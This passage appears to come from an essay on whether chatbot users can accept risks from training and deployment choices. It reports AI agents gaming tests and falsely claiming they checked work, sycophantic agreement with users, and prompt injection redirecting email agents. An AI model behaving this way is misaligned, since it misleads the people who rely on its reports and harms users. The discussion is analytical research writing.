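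Gray Swan tested finished products, so attributing the differences between models to fine-tuning is an inference, though a reasonable one. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, judged that cheating on its own tests was "substantially shaped" by training techniques and not only by capability. The setting also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, with no change in their training.

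### Whether users understand these risks

Sycophantic errors tend to agree with what a user already believes, so they look to her like confirmation. If she has read that a chatbot can make mistakes, she will probably imagine random ones. She has less reason to check an answer that matches her own view, and even less if the chatbot's agreement makes her trust it more. The usual defence of leaving risk with users is that they can check the answers that matter. That defence is therefore weaker here than it was for rare facts.

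Knowing that an answer came from a machine did not protect the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but the experimenters did not test a warning about flattery. Such a warning could be specific and useful: "This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong. Ask your question without saying what you think the answer is." The woman in Addis Ababa could have followed that advice without giving anything up. Some risk would have remained, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors even when the user stated no belief. Still, a user who ignored this warning would have accepted much more of the risk than one who had read only that mistakes happen.

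Developers have little excuse for not disclosing the general tendency toward sycophancy, which researchers had documented before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could not have described that update's particular fault in advance, because it had not found it, but it knew it had no launch test for sycophancy and could have said so. Emergent misalignment is harder to disclose, because a developer may not suspect that the training is connected to the eventual harm. The developer could still tell users which kinds of behaviour it had tested after fine-tuning.

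### Whether satisfaction counts as agreement

A developer might reply that users show they want agreeable answers by rating them highly and coming back for more. It can also seem condescending to tell adults that a product they enjoy is bad for them. This reply is partly right. A person who is lonely, or who wants encouragement with a first novel, may reasonably prefer a warm chatbot to a more accurate one. If a deployer offered her both and explained plainly that the warm one makes more errors, choosing the warm one would be good evidence that she had accepted those errors.

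The satisfaction in the experiments was different, because participants who called the flattering chatbot objective approved of it as an honest adviser, which it was not. Feinberg's distinction between choosing in ignorance and choosing by reason of ignorance applies here, since many might have liked the replies much less if they had known that the chatbot would take their side whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues suspect that preferences would shift if people could see the flattery, but they did not test this. Canterbury's mother may also have welcomed Dr Spence's reassurance, but her relief was not consent to the risk of paralysis.

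High ratings are also weak evidence that users accepted the danger, because the fault itself helps to produce them and they would be high either way. Someone who later brings an injury suit over chatbot conversations may have given those same conversations a thumbs-up. She was rating one answer after reading it, and she had no reason to think she was also agreeing to bear the loss if the answer proved harmful. The ratings that shaped her model came mostly from other people, and their enjoyment cannot authorise a risk to her.

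Satisfaction can still count in a developer's favour when someone asks whether the exchange is fair, because pleasure and comfort are real benefits. But the developer would have to subtract the flattery's harms, such as making people less likely to apologise. When participants wrote letters to the other person in their dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

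### Refusal and scope

Most users can reject a chatbot they find too agreeable, or tell it to be blunt, but they first have to notice the problem. A business choosing an agent is better placed because it can compare published cheating rates and test the candidates on its own work. If, to save money, it picks a model that cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, it has accepted much of the risk. The business's customers haven't accepted that risk, since they may never learn which model it chose.

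The scope of the usual warning is also doubtful. A wrong answer caused by sycophancy is certainly a mistake, so a company can fairly say that the warning covers it. But users can't tell from the word "mistake" how much a choice made in fine-tuning can add to the danger. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, training models to be warmer raised their error rates by about 60% on average, relative to their original rates. Cheating is further from the ordinary meaning of the warning. Someone who asks an agent to check forty medicine leaflets may accept that it will misread one of them without accepting that it will read ten and report that it has checked them all.

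## Risks from deployment

A deployer can change the product around a model without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the model's instructions, keep less of each conversation, or send a question to a different model, and the screen may look the same. Even so, users can see and control more during deployment than at any earlier stage, so they should find it easiest to accept risks then.

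### What the deployer decides

Besides the system prompt, the deployer controls the chatbot's memory, which consists of as much of the current conversation as the model still receives and any notes saved from earlier ones. Filters, which are often smaller models, inspect requests and answers. A *router* picks the model that will reply. Connected tools let the model search the web, read email or change a calendar.

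The deployer also chooses how precisely to store the weights. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits. This compression, called *quantization*, makes a model cheaper to run but slightly alters its answers.

| Choice | What an end user can usually see | What she can usually switch off |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | Nothing, though she can add preferences of her own |
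| Memory | Saved notes and old chats, but not which messages the model still receives | Saved notes |
| Filters | A refusal or a notice | Sometimes the automatic move to another model, but not the filter |
| Choice of model | A name in a menu, sometimes a label on the answer | Depends on her plan |
| Numerical format | Nothing | Nothing |
| Connected tools | The accounts she has linked | Each link |
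| Updates | Release notes, if she looks for them | Nothing, except by picking an older model while it lasts |

Many of the controls affect the chatbot's manner. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth and use of emoji. The woman in Addis Ababa could not have learned from either setting that the model no longer had her message about the allergy.

A deployer can carry an important fact from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI, for example, has a model write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It designed them for rare, high-risk situations such as acute distress, but a deployer could presumably do something similar for drug reactions.

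### Edited instructions

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

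xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Outsiders can now criticise the instructions xAI intends to use. They cannot confirm that the live chatbot is using them, and someone who evades the review process is unlikely to publish the edit. People noticed the change in May because the political remarks were so out of place. They would have more trouble noticing that a deployer had removed an instruction to send people to a pharmacist, since a reply without a referral looks like any other reply.

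Authorised edits can do damage too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to Claude Code, its programming agent, on 16 April 2026 to make the agent less wordy. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. After users complained about the agent's work, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

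### Faults in the service

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's notice of the incident, dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives Anthropic's fuller explanation:

- The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected about 0.8% of those requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the traffic.
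- The second made the software pick tokens that should hardly ever appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- The third sometimes made the software overlook the most probable next token.

About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A fault that affects a small share of messages can still affect many people. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In this case the messages were not independent, because after one of a user's messages went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too.

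Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules, which protect users, also made the faults harder to find because they limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had occurred. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. If Hearn is right, Anthropic might have caught at least one of the bugs earlier through routine testing.

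A fault in March 2026 resembled the loss of the woman's message. To save users money, Anthropic meant Claude Code to discard its older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep discarding reasoning on every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Programmers could at least see that the agent seemed forgetful and repeated itself, but someone who asks a single question about two medicines sees no such pattern.

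### Sending a question to another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Many subscribers were angry when the company began testing this routing later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and would name the active model when asked.

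Users could not turn off the switching between models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called it "not particularly clear" when a switch happened. A forum post, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes OpenAI as explaining that a note reading "Used GPT-5" would sometimes appear under a reply. A note is more useful than an offer to answer questions, because a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks to ask. The router also treats each message separately, so her question might go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer she is worried about.

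OpenAI had a good reason for this rerouting. A person in acute distress may be safer with the slower model, and a deployer needs less permission to lower a risk than to raise it. But routing can also save money or computing capacity. Since March 2026, OpenAI has switched paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In 2026, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its checks for risky cybersecurity work moved some users to another model before the company had added notifications about the switch. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, that it still planned to add them.

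In June 2026 Anthropic went further and deliberately hid a restriction from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety testing. When Fable 5 detected a request about building the most advanced AI models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that flagged requests would openly go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

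Few people with medical questions could have run into that restriction. But a user who had read the system card would have learned only that some answers were deliberately weak, not which ones, so she could not have protected herself.

Anthropic now gives users much more information. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 see a notice when a filter moves their request to another model, and that a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users can turn off the switching, but the filter stays on, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to a less capable model themselves. The filter also checks files, saved memory and search results, so it can be triggered by words the user never typed.

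Everyday health questions are supposed to stay with Opus 5.5, while toxicology requests that could also help an attacker go to Opus 5. A question about a dangerous combination of medicines could conceivably go to Opus 5 by mistake. Anthropic defends similar filtering on Fable 5 by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is a reason to reroute the question, but not to hide the rerouting from the user.

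### Checking which model answered

Labels are useful only if they are true. A company that sells access to a model could secretly run a smaller or more heavily quantized one and keep the savings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of detecting this. Asking the model is unreliable, because models often gave the right family name but gave correct details of their size or numerical format less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make them misidentify themselves. Software that recognises a model by its writing style can usually tell unrelated models apart, but when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

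A statistical test does better in some cases. An auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a genuine copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two of them have the same token:

difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

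If both sets come from the same model, the result should be near zero. Suppose the averages within the sets are 12 matching tokens each and the average between them is 9, so the result is 6. The auditor then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates, perhaps a thousand times. If only 20 of those splits give a result of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

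Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released. A mismatch need not mean fraud or worse answers, since a company may have changed a setting or added a hidden watermark. The data are from 2024, so the offerings may have changed since. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with quantized versions of a smaller model, the test usually failed to detect the substitution.

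A dishonest company could also recognise the auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It ranks each answer from the service among many answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

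All these comparisons require a genuine copy of the model. Outsiders can get one for an open model but not for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so users of those products have to trust the company about which model answered.

### Agents with access to accounts

A user can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may act before its user has seen anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe "dots", agents introduced in September 2026 that keep working between conversations. A subscriber gives her dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and defines what it may do on its own. ChatGPT users can also link their email, calendars and, in the United States, their financial accounts.

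Besides making ordinary errors, an agent is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in an email redirects it. The model receives its user's request and the page or email it is reading as one sequence of tokens, and may treat a stranger's words as an instruction. If a user asks for a summary of her messages, an instruction in one of them might cause the agent to forward a message to somebody else.

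Developers train models to resist prompt injections, with considerable success. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that simulated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded about 1% of the time, and cautioned that this was still a meaningful risk. Because the figure is the share of attacks that succeed, a user cannot work out her own risk without also knowing how often she will meet an attack. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred would succeed is about 63%.

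A user can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach. In its documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI names prompt injection and leaked passwords among the dangers of internet access. It lets users list the sites the agent may visit and advises them to allow only trusted ones. This works well for a programmer whose project needs three websites, but less well for someone who wants help with her inbox, because anyone who knows her address can put text in it.

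### What users can accept here

Claude Code provides a good example of a risk that users could accept. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, because long delays could make the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, and users could reverse it with a command. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

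A programmer who read that explanation and stayed on medium passed the first four tests. She knew that she was giving up some quality for speed, and she could easily refuse. Leaving the setting alone after a clear notice is much better evidence of acceptance than leaving a default that nobody has mentioned. It is still imperfect, since some people dismiss dialog boxes without reading them, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after complaints.

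Rerouting can meet the same standard if the notice appears with the answer and the user can decline the switch. A notice such as "A less capable model answered this question" is easy to understand and gives the user a reason to check the answer. Hidden quantization fails the standard because it is not disclosed. Fable 5's original restriction also failed in practice, because a paragraph in a 319-page document does not notify the person reading a weakened answer.

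Linking an email account to an agent is the clearest act of authorisation at any of the five stages, because the user has to sign in and grant access for that purpose. By doing so, she accepts that the agent may misread a message or put an appointment on the wrong day. Whether she also accepts the risk of prompt injection depends on what the deployer told her, since permission to act on her instructions does not naturally include permission to act on a stranger's. She could accept much of that risk too if the deployer warned her plainly as she linked the account and gave her the option of letting the agent read mail but not send it.

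### From January to June

Suppose the woman in Addis Ababa had opened a ChatGPT account at the start of January 2026 and understood everything she was told. By the end of June, OpenAI had changed the service many times. On 10 January it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. A March update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats", among other things. The same month, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer ones. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that scores for live models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores published at launch.

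OpenAI could reply that the user signed up for ChatGPT, not for GPT-5.2, much as a newspaper subscriber agrees to receive articles not yet written. Users know that software changes, and the updates have generally made answers more accurate. If every change needed new consent, people would soon agree without reading the requests.

This reply is right about changes that don't increase the risk. Someone who accepted a certain rate of wrong answers in January has no complaint in June if the rate has fallen. But an average can improve while one kind of answer gets worse. Most users probably welcomed fewer caveats, and OpenAI removed only those it considered unnecessary, but on a question about medicines a caveat may be the most important sentence in the answer.

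A change to the chatbot can also make a user's past experience misleading. If the chatbot had referred the woman to a pharmacist each time she asked about medicines in January, she could reasonably have come to rely on those referrals. After an update removed the instruction to make them, she would have taken a reply without a referral as reassurance. She would then have been in more danger than a new user, who had not learned to expect referrals. Her agreement in January cannot cover that danger, because the danger depends on her not knowing about the change.

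People can agree in advance to kinds of change, as tissue donors do when they give broad consent to later research. A deployer could tell new users that it will alter the model's tone and speed without asking, but will announce in the chat any change that removes a safeguard from health questions. If it kept that promise, a user who saw the announcement and kept using the model would have accepted the new risk, much as Simmons's board members accept a Tuesday meeting by not objecting. Release notes alone are not enough, because a user has to know they exist and go looking for them.

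Large additions to a service often require new authorisation from the user. An agent cannot read her email until she links the account, for example, but the deployer can change a line of the system prompt without involving her. The deployer therefore tends to ask her about changes she would have noticed, but not about those she cannot see.

### The business that chose the settings

A business that builds on a model has more control over when it changes models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the programming interface unchanged, so businesses using the interface could keep the old model while they tested a replacement. Smaller deployers who had built custom versions of ChatGPT had less choice. As OpenAI explains, a custom version built on a retired model moved automatically to the closest newer one, although business plans kept GPT-4o in custom versions until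 3 April.

A business also receives information that its customers don't. Anthropic's developer documentation lists codes that identify why a filter refused a request. It also warns that a refusal can arrive in the middle of an answer, and that the business should then discard the incomplete text. Automatic switching to another model is off by default for businesses, so a business that uses it has chosen to turn it on.

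A business that writes its own system prompt and chooses its model, filters and tools has accepted the foreseeable results of those choices, but not faults in the developer's servers that it could neither see nor prevent. In the 2025 incident, a business's exposure to such a fault also depended on which supplier it had picked. At worst, the routing bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service.

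If a pharmacy's chatbot switches to a weaker model for some questions, the pharmacy receives a record of the switch. But its customers can accept the weaker answers only if the pharmacy displays a notice about the switch.

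## What documentation and warnings can make known to users

A pharmacy that knows its chatbot has switched models can at least tell its customers. But for most choices made in building a model, the developer publishes either nothing or something that a user will never see or could not use.

### What developers publish

A developer's fullest account of a model is usually its system card. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) contrasted OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-4 with ChatGPT's opening screen, which listed only three limitations, including that the system may "occasionally" generate incorrect information. Three years later, the card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, while the usual warning on a chatbot's screen was a single line.

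*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information, with one point for each item a company had adequately disclosed. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall may reflect a harder test, since only nine items stayed the same, but some companies did publish less than before. On average, companies earned 27% of the available points for disclosures about how they build their models, 46% for the models themselves and 49% for how people use them. The table gives percentages for some narrower areas.

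| Area | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 100 |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Risks of the model | 32 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Measures against those risks | 37 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 100 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
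| Release and versions | 69 | 75 | 88 | 63 | 100 |

The three big chatbot companies disclose a fair amount about how their models should behave but very little about the data used to train them. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that reporting risks could expose them to more claims. But IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can be open despite these pressures. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies that do so earned around five times as many upstream points as the others. Business customers seem to get more answers because they can question a supplier before signing a contract.

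A high score means a company published information, not that its model is safe. None of the 100 items covers how many tokens each language needs, so a company with a perfect score might not have disclosed how much Amharic text fits in the context window.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. The AI Office, which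 supervises those models, has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL confirms.

The amendments also kept the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That notice is of little use to someone who chose to open a chatbot and so already knows it is AI.

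The training summary could be more useful, though mainly to researchers. Under the European Commission's template, a large developer must list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A researcher could search the list for health sites with a record of false advice. But a small blog would probably fall outside the top 10%, and the list would not show which pages the developer kept after filtering.

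California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning, and any personal information or synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). They must post it before releasing a system or substantially updating one, and fine-tuning counts as a substantial update if it materially changes performance. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

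xAI has sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law compels speech, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The trial judge refused a temporary block on 4 March because, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports, xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies. Lawfare notes that the ruling may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

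The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation supporting California in the case, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. OpenAI's summary is too broad to help consumers much with those decisions. California's defence makes it hard to demand more detail, because the state answers the trade-secret complaint by saying that the law requires only high-level descriptions. Descriptions general enough to protect every trade secret would not warn users about any particular source.

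### Tracing an answer to its source

Some tools can search a model's training text for possible sources of an answer. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its own open models. It finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training text, which runs to trillions of tokens, and displays the matching documents within seconds. If the woman in Addis Ababa had used one of these models, and it had copied the false blog's wording, anyone could have found the page. But a match does not prove that the page caused the answer, and a model that paraphrased the blog might leave no match.

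Researchers can also estimate how adding a passage to the training text would change the probability of an answer. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023, using *influence functions*, for models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the answer rather than its wording. The method could therefore find sources that a word search misses, but it requires the weights and the training text.

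For a commercial chatbot, normally only the developer has both the model's weights and its training data. Making the weights downloadable seldom solves this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. However, a Swiss public consortium has released a model with its weights, data and training code.

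Outsiders can more easily compare two versions of a model, by asking both the same questions while both are available. Interpreting the results still takes skill. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the model's usual answer had changed, but neither version could do the task. A user who had read only the first report would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

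### What users believe and notice

Many people misunderstand how chatbots answer questions. In an American poll by the Searchlight Institute in August 2025, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who believes the first may take the warning "can make mistakes" to mean that a database entry is out of date, and would have no reason to suspect that the model had made up the answer.

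People also judge answers by their length and wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own measured confidence improved people's estimates. A developer can therefore use wording to convey some information about how reliable an answer is, but a model's ordinary wording often misleads users about this.

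Users notice unreliable answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used software to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots into the categories of a US government risk framework. Reliability was the most common concern, though posts about particular products tended to raise other concerns, such as privacy with Gemini. Reddit's users are not typical, and people can report only what they notice. If a user's mention of her allergy had dropped out of the context window, she would probably complain about a bad answer without mentioning the tokenizer, which affects how much text fits in the window.

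### Experiments with warnings

The wording of a warning can change how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some people still followed wrong answers, but the experiment is good evidence that a warning attached to a particular answer can protect a user.

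However, reducing reliance is not always an improvement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words. Their 400 participants answered logic or estimation questions, saw a model's advice, and answered again. The interventions made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

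A warning can make users reject correct answers. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and a warning leads a user to reject 20 of the 100 at random. On average, she avoids two errors and loses 18 correct answers. If she checks those 20 with a pharmacist instead, she loses only time, so a warning that tells her whom to ask is more useful than one that only makes her suspicious.

Labelling advice as coming from AI mainly affects how people judge it, and does not help them tell good AI advice from bad. In two experiments with 2,280 people, published in 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues found that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and were less willing to follow it if they thought AI had been involved. In Cheng and colleagues' flattery experiments, however, such a label did not weaken the replies' influence.

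### Disclaimers in medical answers

Medical disclaimers have become rare in language models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional, or could not give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

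The models rarely included such a disclaimer when answering questions about medicines and their interactions. The average across all years was 2.5%, and the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.3%. Whichever of these models the woman had used, its answer would probably not have included one.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, and including it makes a large difference. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports how four models answered 227 real patients' queries in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was firmer for urgent cases. But the queries were about undiagnosed symptoms, and the study excluded patients already receiving treatment, so the result may not apply to someone asking whether to combine two medicines.

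Newer figures also vary with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on low back pain, and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues had found them in only about 1–2% of answers about chest X-rays from OpenAI's late-2024 models. The decline that Sharma and colleagues measured is real for their questions, but disclaimers have evidently not vanished everywhere. A referral is also more useful to a patient than a statement that software is not a doctor.

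Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Matching the disclaimer to the seriousness of the case matters more than including one every time. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A patient who used the disclaimer to decide which answers to check would have done little better than chance.

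### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers should largely give up on protecting people through mandated disclosure. They argue that it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Each step often fails. A single document can overload its reader, and even short ones add up, because the same person also gets notices from her bank, her doctor and the websites she uses. Most people do not want to study each decision, and they sensibly spend their time on other things.

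They also think disclosure can do harm, because it lets lawmakers appear to have dealt with a problem at little expense when they should have regulated it, and gives companies a notice to point to when something goes wrong. They don't think shortening the documents would make disclosure work, because complicated choices stay complicated. These arguments apply fully to a 319-page system card offered as a warning to users, and largely to a training summary. They apply less to a notice that appears when the chatbot stops receiving a user's earlier messages, because the notice is short and the user can act on it at once by repeating the message that matters.

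Researchers dispute whether even short, well-timed notices work. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region. Before relying on notices, a deployer should therefore test whether they change what users do.

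Defenders of disclosure reply that documents can be useful even if ordinary users don't read them. Few small shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts do, and regulators can punish the company if the accounts are false. OpenAI's published vocabularies have already allowed Somide, Arimbur and others to measure token premiums. An insurer could use test results to decide whether to cover a hospital's chatbot, and a regulator could compare a training summary with the developer's own records.

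This reply is a persuasive reason to require documents if someone has the skill, time and access to check them, but it does not show that users have accepted any risk. Expert readers may push a developer to build a safer model, which reduces the risk to users. However, an analyst's having read about the remaining risk does not mean that a user has agreed to it.

### Letting someone else decide

A user could rely on an expert to judge for her, as patients rely on a doctor to choose a drug. A consumer organisation or a patients' association might recommend chatbots for particular purposes. It would have to be independent of the companies and have the information that the transparency index finds missing.

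Independent testing depends less on information that only developers have, since a tester can measure how often answers about medicines are wrong without knowing why. It could give users a rough likelihood of harm, which a general warning leaves out. But rare dangers are hard to measure. If a tester asks 1,000 representative questions and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million answers, at a 95% confidence level. The results also apply only to the version tested, so someone has to repeat the test after significant updates.

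Software can make some choices for a user. A browser setting called Global Privacy Control, for example, sends websites a standing request to limit the use of her data. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, object that major browsers such as Chrome and Safari do not offer it, that it cannot distinguish between sites, and that she still has to understand the choice. An AI agent could make finer distinctions by predicting her preferences, but it would need a lot of data about her and might predict wrongly. If she relied on an agent to choose a chatbot, she would also bear the risks of how the agent was built.

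Kyi and colleagues propose *consent assemblies* instead. A randomly selected panel that resembles the affected population would hear from different sides, deliberate, and decide whether to permit a use of data and on what conditions. Ireland has used similar panels to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. Kyi and colleagues have not yet tried out their design for data.

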